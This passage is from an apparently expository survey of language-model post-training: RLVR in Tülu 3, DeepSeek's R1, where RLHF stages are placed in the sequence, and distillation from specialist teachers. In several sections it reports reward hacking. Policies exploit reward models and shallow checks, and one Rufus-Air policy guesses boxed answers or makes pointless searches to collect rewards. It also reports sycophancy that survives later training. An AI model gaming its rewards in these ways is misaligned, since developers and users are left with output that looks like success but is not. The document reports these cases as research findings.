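The Tülu 3 team chose a reward of 10 for each correct response after pilot runs and did not tune it further. The training set had 29,946 prompts, although Lambert's textbook gives about 10,000. Half the prompts were mathematics problems from the training sets of two benchmarks, GSM8K (grade-school level) and MATH (competition level). For these, a program extracted the final answer and compared it with the correct one. The other half were instructions with an added constraint, such as a fixed number of paragraphs, and a separate function checked each type of constraint.

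A model can be trained for much longer on a verifiable reward than on a learned one, because a verifiable reward doesn't become less reliable as the policy changes. For example, a program that compares two numbers works as well after 10,000 training steps as it did at the start.

A right-or-wrong reward also gives the policy less incentive to keep moving away from the reference model. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time. The closest policy that always solves it gives only the correct answers, in the same relative proportions as before, and its KL divergence from the reference model is ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6. With a KL coefficient β of 0.05, as in the final run for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, the penalty is 0.23 against a reward of 10. Moving further would increase the penalty without increasing the reward.

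A check that counts paragraphs does not assess their content, and Lambert and colleagues saw over-optimisation on prompts with this kind of check. In their experiments, policies that moved further from the starting model usually had lower average scores across all tests. A check can also reject correct answers. On MATH, checking three places for the final answer instead of one sometimes raised a model's measured score by up to 10 points, so the team also used the more flexible version for training.

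### Tülu 3

The Tülu 3 models started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and went through three stages:

1. SFT on 939,344 prompts, many of them written by language models.
2. DPO on preference pairs, some of which included answers from the team's own SFT model. The best mixture had 354,192 pairs.
3. RLVR with PPO.

The table gives the average test score after each stage. The largest model's averages come from a slightly different set of tests, so they are not directly comparable with the others.

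| Parameters | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| 70 billion | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| 405 billion | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |

The preference stage improved the models more than RLVR did at every size. RLVR's gains were mostly in the skills it trained. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it raised the GSM8K score from 84.3 to 87.6 and the MATH score from 42.0 to 43.7, while the safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5. At 405 billion parameters, DPO had lowered the MATH score from 63.4 to 59.9, and RLVR raised it to 67.3. Both benchmarks favour RLVR because its training problems came from the same benchmarks as the test problems.

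The team used PPO for checkable rewards but not for preferences. In a trial on preferences, PPO scored slightly below DPO on average and took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took four hours on one. Adding a reward model's scores to the checkable reward made the results noisier, so the team kept the two kinds of training apart.

Training on preferences came last in InstructGPT but second to last in Tülu 3, before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Experiments gave some support for this order. On GSM8K, reinforcement learning reached the same training reward from the SFT model as from the DPO model, but the SFT model had to move further from its starting point. Starting from the stronger model usually gave better results on test problems.

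Ai2 kept the order of SFT, DPO and RLVR for later models, including the Olmo 3 family. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that 1,000 steps of RLVR gave consistently better results when training started from the DPO model rather than the SFT model. The DPO stage relied on delta learning, which requires only that one answer in each pair be better than the other. Further SFT on the preferred answers alone lowered every score, so the comparison with the worse answers contributed to DPO's gains.

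Putting RLVR last does not remove faults introduced in the preference stage. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the rate of sycophantic agreement in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 more than doubled after DPO, and that the increase persisted through RLVR. Checking a model's mathematics answers does not penalize it for sycophancy in other conversations.

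### R1-Zero

DeepSeek used checkable rewards on a much larger scale. In January 2025 it released R1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before its answer, and an experimental model, R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to its base model, without SFT. The researchers suspected that human examples would limit the ways of reasoning the model could discover.

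The researchers prompted the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct result and one for using the tags. The researchers did not use a reward model for reasoning tasks because, in their experience, policies learned to exploit such models during long training. Retraining the reward model in response would have taken more computation and complicated the process.

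At each step, the policy generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and GRPO compared the answers to the same question. After 10,400 steps, it had generated about 5.3 million answers, roughly 20 times as many as in InstructGPT's PPO run. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised it to 86.7%.

The base model's initial success rate helps explain why the run could start without examples. If a model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, a group of 16 answers has a 93% chance of including a correct one. At a success rate of 1%, the chance falls to 15%, and the model learns nothing from most groups. R1-Zero's post-training used no demonstrations, but its base model had already been trained on many worked solutions. DeepSeek acknowledges that the pretraining data included a great deal of mathematics and code,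 and that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

The model's answers grew much longer during training, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. DeepSeek presents this as the model learning to re-examine its work. "Wait" was rare early on and became common after about step 8,000. The researchers doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, so the higher limit may have contributed to the change.

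R1-Zero was a poor assistant. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and its training had covered little besides reasoning problems. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a GPT-4 model to compare pairs of answers to general requests, it won only 24.7% of comparisons.

### The four steps of R1

DeepSeek built R1 to keep the reasoning and fix these faults.

1. **Cold-start SFT.** R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each of thousands of problems, and the researchers kept those that were correct and readable. Annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational, first-person style, a language model used these as a guide to rewrite more, and people checked the results. DeepSeek chose the style to suit users, and warned that it might lead them to trust the model more than they should.
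2. **Reinforcement learning on reasoning.** This used the same kind of checks as R1-Zero, plus a reward for the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, the language reward slightly lowered programming scores, but DeepSeek kept it because people found the output easier to read.
3. **A new round of SFT.** The researchers sampled solutions from the step 2 model and kept the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. They added roughly 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions, translation and other general tasks, for a total of 804,745. They then went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on this set.
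4. **Mixed reinforcement learning.** Reasoning problems again earned checkable rewards, while general requests earned scores from two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

The helpfulness model in the last step learned from AI feedback. DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier assistant, judged each pair of answers four times, with the order shuffled to cancel any preference for the first answer. The researchers kept 66,000 pairs with a clear average preference and ensured that preferred and rejected answers were similar in length overall. For safety, they used 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. The helpfulness score covered only the final answer, to interfere less with the reasoning, while the safety score covered both.

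| Test | R1-Zero | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (difficult user requests) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

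The small cold-start set made the model better at following instructions and much worse at mathematics. Reinforcement learning in step 2 recovered most of the loss in mathematics but had mixed effects on the two tests of general requests. The last step mainly improved results on those two tests, adding 25.5 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 16.7 on ArenaHard. It added only 1.7 points on the AIME mathematics test, or half a problem out of 30.

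Those two large gains probably overstate the improvement that people would notice. A GPT-4 model judged both tests, and DeepSeek-V3 had labelled the preference pairs using ArenaHard's prompt format, so the training closely resembled one of the tests. Votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, give some independent support for an improvement. A week after its release, R1 shared first place in the site's ranking that adjusts for length and formatting.

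DeepSeek used the preference rewards for only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. With more steps, the policy began to exploit the helpfulness model, and the reward kept rising while the score on Codeforces programming problems fell. OpenAI had seen the same over-optimisation with summaries in 2020, but here it weakened reasoning ability that the earlier stages had built.

Those 400 steps, at 512 answers each, covered about 205,000 answers, some of them to reasoning problems. InstructGPT's whole PPO run covered about 256,000. The preference part of reinforcement learning had therefore stayed roughly the same size, while the rest had grown much larger.

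### More GPU time than pretraining

R1 and R1-Zero together took about 147,000 GPU-hours, including 5,000 to create the SFT data. DeepSeek put the cost at $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Lambert compares R1 with two open models from late 2026, Reflection AI's Beam and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small.

| Model | Pretraining, GPU-hours | Reinforcement learning, GPU-hours | Ratio |
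|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 5% |
| Beam, October 2026 | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | over 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | about 0.11 million (estimate) | about 0.44 million | about 4 times (estimate) |

Beam used 10,500 GPUs for four weeks of reinforcement learning and made more than 100 million attempts at tasks. The estimate for Inkling 2 Small relies on a guess at the number of GPUs used in pretraining, because Thinking Machines published only how long pretraining took. The model's high ratio also comes from a very short pretraining run. Its reinforcement learning took about a sixteenth as much GPU time as Beam's.

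Counting GPU-hours overstates how much computation reinforcement learning uses relative to pretraining, because the GPUs often wait for data while the policy generates answers. Suppose pretraining uses 40% of a GPU's peak speed and reinforcement learning uses 10%. Beam's ratio of 1.7 in GPU-hours would then be about 0.4 in operations, and Inkling 2 Small's ratio of 4 would be 1. The growth since R1 is still very large.

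Company-wide estimates show the same trend. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Lambert, estimates that pretraining's share of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing falls from 67% in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while the share for post-training and reinforcement learning rises from 5% to 55%. The figures for the later quarters are projections.

Developers spend this much because performance keeps improving as computation increases. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a training method that "sustains long, log-linear performance improvement", meaning that each doubling of computation adds about the same number of points. If each doubling adds two points, gaining ten takes 32 times the computation.

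The tasks have also become longer. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) shows data from a day of Microsoft's training, in which a typical attempt at a mathematics or science problem took 7 minutes. A typical software engineering task took 93 minutes and 249 turns, as the model edited files, ran programs and read the results. Lambert notes that computing is also needed for language models that grade work no program can check, and for systems that monitor the policy's reasoning for misbehaviour. OpenAI estimated that monitoring took about 20% as much computing as running the models being monitored.

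Most of this training isn't RLHF. Lambert describes reinforcement learning at the leading companies as agents practising in around a million environments, each with a task, tools and a way to score the result. The distinction between this and RLHF isn't perfectly sharp, because a language model that grades an essay is closer to a reward model than to a test suite, and developers may have fitted it to human judgments. But the increase from 5% to more than 100% of pretraining time is very weak evidence of how much developers now train on human comparisons.

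### Whether open groups can keep up

In his Cornell talk of November 2026, Lambert argued that complete, state-of-the-art post-training is quickly moving out of reach for groups without large resources, as pretraining had by early 2023. He thinks the problem is solvable, but only with a lot of funding and commitment. His own projects show how fast the scale has changed. Reinforcement learning for the largest Tülu 3 model took 46 hours on 256 GPUs, or about 11,800 GPU-hours. Beam's took about 7.1 million GPU-hours, 600 times as many, on newer and faster chips. Even at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for older chips, that would cost $14 million.

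Deutscher (2026) reports in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* that the company released Beam's parameters and the methods used to train it. Others can study the recipe and build on the model, but they would still need the GPUs to repeat the training run. According to Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, Beam scored below the best Chinese open models on a test of command-line tasks, so groups outside the United States were also releasing strong models.

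Smaller projects can still use RLVR, which Lambert does not dispute. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model from JetBrains, a maker of programming tools. Its post-training had only two stages, SFT and then RLVR on mathematics and runnable programs. JetBrains released the base model and both finished versions. But Mellum 2 competes with open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, and JetBrains could afford to pretrain it on 10.6 trillion tokens, so it does not show that a small group could match the leading models.

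A cheaper method is to train a model on another model's outputs. DeepSeek fine-tuned six open models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on the 800,000 examples from R1's third step. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that they reasoned better than the ordinary assistant versions of the same models, even without reinforcement learning. Like Alpaca's developers in 2023, groups that use this method depend on someone else to pay for the larger training run.

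Lambert also sees room for research that needs less computing power. In the same talk, he said the open literature on post-training has "a lot of empty space" around ideas that will still matter in five years or more.

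## Where the preference stage now stands in training

Most of the computing power used for reinforcement learning now goes to training with checkable rewards, but no program can check whether a reply is clear, tactful or well written. Many developers still train for those qualities with a reward model or another model acting as judge, and they disagree about when to do it. Amazon does this training last. Nvidia did it straight after SFT, then moved it to the middle. DeepSeek mixed it with other reinforcement learning, and JetBrains left it out. Several developers now train specialist models separately and merge them, so they mostly don't have to choose an order. Most developers who publish such recipes make open models, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google may train differently.

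### Last, after the rewards that are hard to exploit

To build Rufus-Air, Chang and colleagues followed SFT with six stages of reinforcement learning on reasoning, programming, instruction following, general tool use, software engineering and web search. They broadly ordered the stages from the hardest reward to exploit to the easiest, and ran RLHF seventh and last to give the policy as little time as possible to exploit the reward model.

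The team made an exception for instruction following. In that stage, a language model judged answers against a rubric (a list of criteria), but the stage ran before two others whose rewards came from fixed rules and software tests. The team saw no serious exploitation and thought this was because the model being trained already followed instructions fairly well.

The argument about time is weaker than it seems, because a 29-step stage takes the same number of steps wherever it comes in the sequence. Running the preference stage last prevents later stages from building on its faults or undoing its improvements. But as Chang and colleagues acknowledge, this order doesn't protect skills learned in earlier stages, because every stage changes the same parameters.

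The team included RLHF because answers had grown longer during the earlier stages without becoming correspondingly more useful, and because no earlier reward checked the final answer for harmful or incoherent content. They used GRPO instead of DPO so that the reward would apply to the policy's own answers. An open 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scored the answers, so the project needed no new human labels.

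Finding suitable prompts took several attempts. The team settled on 75,815 prompts from Anthropic's 2022 dialogue data, after three alternatives had failed:

- The full set of about 112,000 Anthropic prompts, including those whose recorded answers were empty or otherwise unusable, made the model noticeably worse at programming and following instructions.
- Prompts from Nvidia's HelpSteer3 were more varied, but the reward model had trouble scoring the answers. The reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse.
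- Prompts with complex instructions or agent tasks didn't work because the reward model couldn't reliably tell whether an answer met all the requirements.

The prompts that worked were probably among the easiest to judge, since preferred answers in the Anthropic data average 79 tokens, compared with 439 in HelpSteer3. The reward model's ability to judge answers therefore seems to have limited which prompts the preference stage could cover. Training used only the prompts from Anthropic's dataset, so its many doubtful labels could not directly affect the policy.

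A length penalty lowered the reward for overlong answers only when their score was positive. The team released the model from step 29 of the run. The table compares it with the model before RLHF.

| Test | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2, difficult prompts | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 38.6 | 53.0 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 80.0 | 80.7 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 85.0 | 83.8 |
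| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Seal-0 (web search) | 54.0 | 51.4 |

RLHF substantially improved open-ended answers and changed most other results very little. The Arena-Hard figures are win rates against an early GPT-4, judged by a Claude model. Chang and colleagues also tracked the reward on Arena-Hard prompts during training, so the gains may be slightly overstated if this influenced which training step they chose. Even after RLHF, Rufus-Air scored lower on creative writing than GLM-4.5-Air (60.3), the base model developer's own finished model. The team describes its order of stages as "one that worked, not one shown to be optimal".

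### First, to make reasoning shorter

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They put RLHF immediately after SFT and followed it with separate stages for instruction following, mathematics, competitive programming and software engineering.

RLHF was the first stage after SFT because the SFT models were wordy and repetitive. Small and medium-sized models left 15% to 20% of their answers to AIME problems unfinished at a limit of 32,000 tokens. In RLHF, the reward model normally scored only the final answer. If the policy never finished reasoning, the reward model scored the whole unfinished text, usually low, so the policy learned to reach an answer sooner.

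The table follows the 14-billion-parameter model through the first two stages of reinforcement learning and gives its scores at the end of all five.

| Test | SFT | RLHF | Instruction following | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard (difficult user requests) | 76.9 | 93.1 | 90.2 | 89.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 63.1 | 72.3 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 34.5 | 38.8 | 38.4 | 43.1 |
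| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 81.1 | 81.8 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 69.8 | 56.2 | 81.3 | 81.9 |

RLHF accounted for 9.2 of the 11.5 points that the model gained on LiveCodeBench, although the RLHF prompts included no mathematics or competitive programming. The team had removed those prompts because the reward model was less reliable than a program at checking such answers. In an early experiment, keeping the mathematics prompts lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2%.

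The gain most likely came from the model wasting fewer tokens and finishing more of its programs. If so, the result is good evidence for training a model to be concise before training it to reason, but weaker evidence that human preferences improve reasoning. A simple reward for brevity might have produced some of the same improvement.

RLHF also made the model much worse at following precise instructions. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the reward model, which favoured qualities that can conflict with strict constraints. The next stage corrected the problem but risked creating the opposite one, because its automatic checks ignored the quality of the writing. For their dedicated reasoning models, the team therefore combined the program's check with the reward model:

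reward = 1 + sigmoid(normalised reward-model score) if the answer passes the check, and 0 if it fails

The normalised score is how many standard deviations an answer's score is above or below the average for the same prompt. A passing answer one standard deviation above average gets a reward of 1.73, and one a standard deviation below gets 1.27. A failing answer gets no reward, however well written it is. With this reward, the model gained 25.1 points on IFEval and lost 2.9 on ArenaHard. The Tülu 3 team had found that adding a reward model's scores to a checkable reward made its results noisier, so how developers combine the two may matter.

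The Nvidia team also tried other orders. In an early version, they trained on mathematics and programming before RLHF. They later found that when they ran RLHF first, the model began mathematics training with better results and needed fewer training steps. Training on instruction following before RLHF gave much worse results for a model that could answer with or without written reasoning.

Like Amazon's team, they had trouble with unfamiliar prompts. When the RLHF prompts differed from those in the reward model's training data, the rewards became misleading and training sometimes collapsed. They restricted RLHF to prompts from that data and used a 72-billion-parameter reward model trained on 82,000 preference pairs. Smaller reward models' scores depended more on style and less on overall quality.

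### What Nvidia changed in the next version

In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) moved RLHF to the middle of the training sequence. Their new model had 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token. Its training began with instruction following, then a mixture of science questions, tool use and structured output. Next came distillation, then RLHF, and finally training on long documents, competitive programming and software engineering.

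Instruction following now came before RLHF because it could make general answers worse, while the new form of RLHF had almost no effect on instruction following. This is a large change from the first version, in which RLHF cost the 14-billion-parameter model more than 13 points on IFEval. Several differences could explain it:

| RLHF setting | Nemotron-Cascade | Nemotron-Cascade 2 |
|---|---|---|
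| Source of the reward | Model that outputs one score | Model that reasons about pairs of answers |
| Size of that model | 72 billion | 235 billion |
| KL coefficient | 0 | 0.03 |
| Training steps | about 800 | about 30 |
| Answers generated | about 819,000 | about 61,000 |

The last row is the number of steps times the number of answers in each batch. Nemotron-Cascade 2 generated far fewer answers but judged them more thoroughly. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the judge compared every possible pair, which makes 120 comparisons per prompt and 15,360 for a batch of 128 prompts. The judge reasoned about the strengths and weaknesses of both answers in a pair before scoring them. Concise answers received a bonus only if they were good enough.

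Yang and colleagues also stopped using RLHF to train answers without written reasoning alongside answers with it. Including the answers without reasoning had slightly improved some results but made the model so much worse at following instructions that later training could not fully repair the damage.

They conclude that the best order of training stages is "not a universal constant" and depends on how the model behaves. Comparing the two Nvidia projects doesn't isolate the effect of order, because they also used different base models, examples and rewards. But the projects show that a developer can move the preference stage when its side effects change.

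### Mixed with other rewards, or left out

Developers can train on everything at once instead of choosing an order. The model keeps practising mathematics while it learns to write better replies, so new skills are less likely to overwrite old ones. DeepSeek did this in the last stage of R1 and again with V3.2, which combined reasoning, agent and alignment training in one reinforcement learning stage. Alibaba's Qwen3 finished with a general stage that used both rule-based rewards and a reward model trained on human preferences. *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes combining checkable rewards with the model's own judgments of its answers against a rubric. OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4o update also combined several reward signals.

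Mixed training is harder to run efficiently. Wang and colleagues point out that a program can check a mathematics answer almost instantly, whereas checking code means running it. In the programming stage of Nemotron-Cascade 2, testing 2,048 programs took about seven minutes on 384 processor cores. In a synchronous mixed run, training on the mathematics answers would have to wait for those tests. The tasks also need different length limits and training settings. Yang and colleagues therefore mixed only tasks that took similar amounts of time and didn't harm one another.

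JetBrains omitted the preference stage from Mellum 2 and used only checkable rewards, both for the version that answers directly and for the one that writes out its reasoning (Kojic et al.). This is reasonable for a model that specialises in software, because tests can check much of what its users want. It would be riskier for a model used mainly for advice or creative writing.

A model can still learn other people's preferences without its own preference stage by training on another model's answers, as Alpaca and Vicuna did in 2023. Rufus-Air's SFT data also includes some answers from DeepSeek's R1.

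### Training specialists and merging them

In 2026 several developers adopted multi-teacher on-policy distillation, which lets them train for different goals in parallel. It usually works as follows:

1. Developers make copies of a model after SFT and train each copy on one area, such as mathematics, programming or general conversation. These specialists become the teachers.
2. A student model, often another copy from the same stage, writes an answer to a prompt.
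3. The system sends the answer to the teacher for that kind of prompt. The teacher doesn't write its own answer. It calculates the probability it would have given each of the student's tokens.
4. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, and less likely if the teacher gives it a lower one.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the loss as a weighted sum over the teachers:

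loss = sum of weight × KL(student, teacher)

Many systems estimate this from the tokens that the student actually wrote. In Yang and colleagues' version, each token has its own advantage:

advantage = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the advantage is 0.69 and the token becomes more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.1 instead, the advantage is −1.39 and the token becomes less likely. RLHF with GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, whereas with a teacher the advantage can be positive for one token and negative for the next.

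The method is closely related to RLHF. Suppose a teacher has reached the exact optimum of the RLHF objective. Substituting the formula for that optimum into the KL divergence gives

β × KL(student, teacher) = β × log Z − (average reward − β × KL(student, reference))

Training can't change β × log Z, so a student that minimises the loss also maximises the RLHF objective. In the earlier example with three answers and β = 1, a student identical to the reference model scores 0.50 on that objective, and the optimal policy scores 0.77. The difference of 0.27 equals the divergence between that student and an optimal teacher.

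In practice, teachers don't reach the optimum, so the student learns the teacher's faults along with everything else. But the advantages fall to zero once the student matches the teacher. Training therefore doesn't push the student to exploit a reward model further than the teacher already has, whereas training directly on the reward does.

### How well merging works

Yang and colleagues compared distillation with RLHF from the same starting model, using the Arena-Hard v2 test.

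| Training | Steps | Difficult prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| RLHF | 100 | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| RLHF | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| Distillation | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

Distillation needed a third as many steps as the longer RLHF run and did better on difficult prompts. The difference in generated answers may be even larger. The team used 512 answers per step for distillation and 2,048 in its main RLHF stage. At those rates, the distillation run would have used about 27,000 answers and the longer RLHF run about 328,000.

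However, these figures exclude the training of the teachers, one of which had been through RLHF. Distillation is an efficient way to transfer what that teacher learned, but the teacher must still be trained first. The other two teachers may also have contributed to the student's lead on difficult prompts.

*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) found that the student matched or beat the strongest teacher in most areas, with mathematics and programming as the main examples. DeepSeek replaced V3.2's entire mixed stage with distillation from more than ten teachers. The company says this practically avoids the performance loss common in mixed reinforcement learning and in methods that combine the specialists' parameters directly.

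DeepSeek's main technical change was to compare the student's and teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. Using only the token the student wrote gives a noisy estimate of the KL divergence between them. Suppose the student gives two tokens 50% each and the teacher gives them 90% and 10%. The KL divergence is 0.51, but the estimate from one sampled token is either −0.59 or 1.61. DeepSeek found that this noise often made training unstable.

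The full comparison takes much more memory. For an answer of 10,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the teacher produces a billion probabilities. DeepSeek instead stores the output of the teacher's last internal layer and recalculates the probabilities from it when needed. *Motif 3* (2026) describes software that can also use the full vocabulary, but the model's developers used only the sampled tokens. They merged seven specialists and switched off the checkable rewards during distillation, so the student learned only from its teachers.

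Distillation can also restore abilities that a model loses over successive training stages. Z.ai's GLM-5 went through reinforcement learning on reasoning, then agent tasks, then general requests, and afterward learned from models saved at the end of earlier stages. In Nemotron-Cascade 2, the mathematics teacher was the original SFT model, because later training had shortened the model's reasoning and could make its mathematics worse.

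With these methods, developers still have to decide which teacher handles each prompt and how much weight to give it. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds that they must also handle conflicts between specialists' behaviour. For instance, a request to explain a program to a nervous beginner could go to a programming teacher or a general one, and the two might favour different answers.

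### Which teachers learned from preferences

Nvidia is clear about the role of preference training in its distillation. One of the three teachers for Nemotron-Cascade 2 had gone from SFT straight to RLHF, and the merged model then had a further RLHF stage. For a later model, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) gives the share of prompts that each teacher handled in two rounds of distillation:

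| Teacher | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks | 35% | none |
| Reasoning | 25% | none |
| Alignment, trained with RLHF | 20% | 30% |
| Using tools with images | 15% | 20% |
| Reasoning about images | none | 20% |
| Video | none | 20% |
| The model's own earlier checkpoint | 5% | 10% |

The RLHF-trained teacher had the largest share of the second round, so preference training remained important even though it was no longer a separate final stage. Like the KL penalty, the prompts in the last row train the student to stay close to an earlier version of itself.

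The second round also limits how strongly a teacher can discourage a token. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.0004, the ordinary advantage is −6.9. Nvidia limits negative advantages to about −0.22, which makes training steadier after the student has learned from one set of teachers. The smaller Lightning model was trained without distillation.

The published descriptions of other models are less clear about which teachers learned from preferences. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a first round of distillation from general and agent teachers, after which Nvidia trained more teachers from the merged student and distilled again. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot AI trained nine teachers for Kimi K3, covering general, agent and programming tasks at three levels of reasoning effort. The general teachers are the most likely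 to have learned from preferences, but their name alone does not establish that.

For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek still used reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to check, but replaced conventional reward models with a language model that judged the answers against rubrics.

### Judges with rubrics

A rubric lists the criteria for a high score. For a letter of condolence, the criteria might be that it mentions the person who died, offers no unwanted advice and stays under 200 words. People can inspect and dispute these criteria, as they can the principles in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. The criteria can also be written separately for each task, whereas a reward model's criteria have to be learned from the comparisons in its training data.

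In *DeepSeek-V4*, the policy is also the judge, and reinforcement learning trains it to evaluate answers as well as write them. DeepSeek says that the judge can use its reasoning ability when scoring answers, and that the method performs better with only a small, varied set of human annotations. This could greatly reduce the cost of preference training, but a model that misses an error while writing an answer may also miss it while judging the answer.

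Rufus-Air provides some evidence that rubrics can work. Its instruction-following stage, which used a rubric and a separate judge, raised the score on IFBench from 63.8 to 77.8 and on Multi-challenge, a test of long conversations, from 31.1 to 55.8. Because these gains concern whether the model did what the user asked, they are weaker evidence that rubrics work for matters of taste, for which Chang and colleagues still used a conventional reward model.

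Model judges can also be inconsistent. In the web-search stage for Rufus-Air, the judge compared each final answer with a known correct one and could award partial credit, but it sometimes gave the same answer different scores. GRPO can magnify these errors when it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

Chang and colleagues tested the effect by training two models that differed only in this division. During training, the model without it scored between 55.8% and 64.8% on held-out questions. The model with it scored between 49.7% and 58.7%, and was less accurate every time the two were compared at the same point in training.

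The simple rules used alongside a judge can fail too. In the same stage, the team gave a small bonus for putting the final answer in a box, but removed it after the policy learned to collect it by guessing without searching. They then required at least two successful tool calls before an answer could receive a positive reward. A policy could still make two pointless searches and answer from memory, so the team read the model's attempts to look for such cases.
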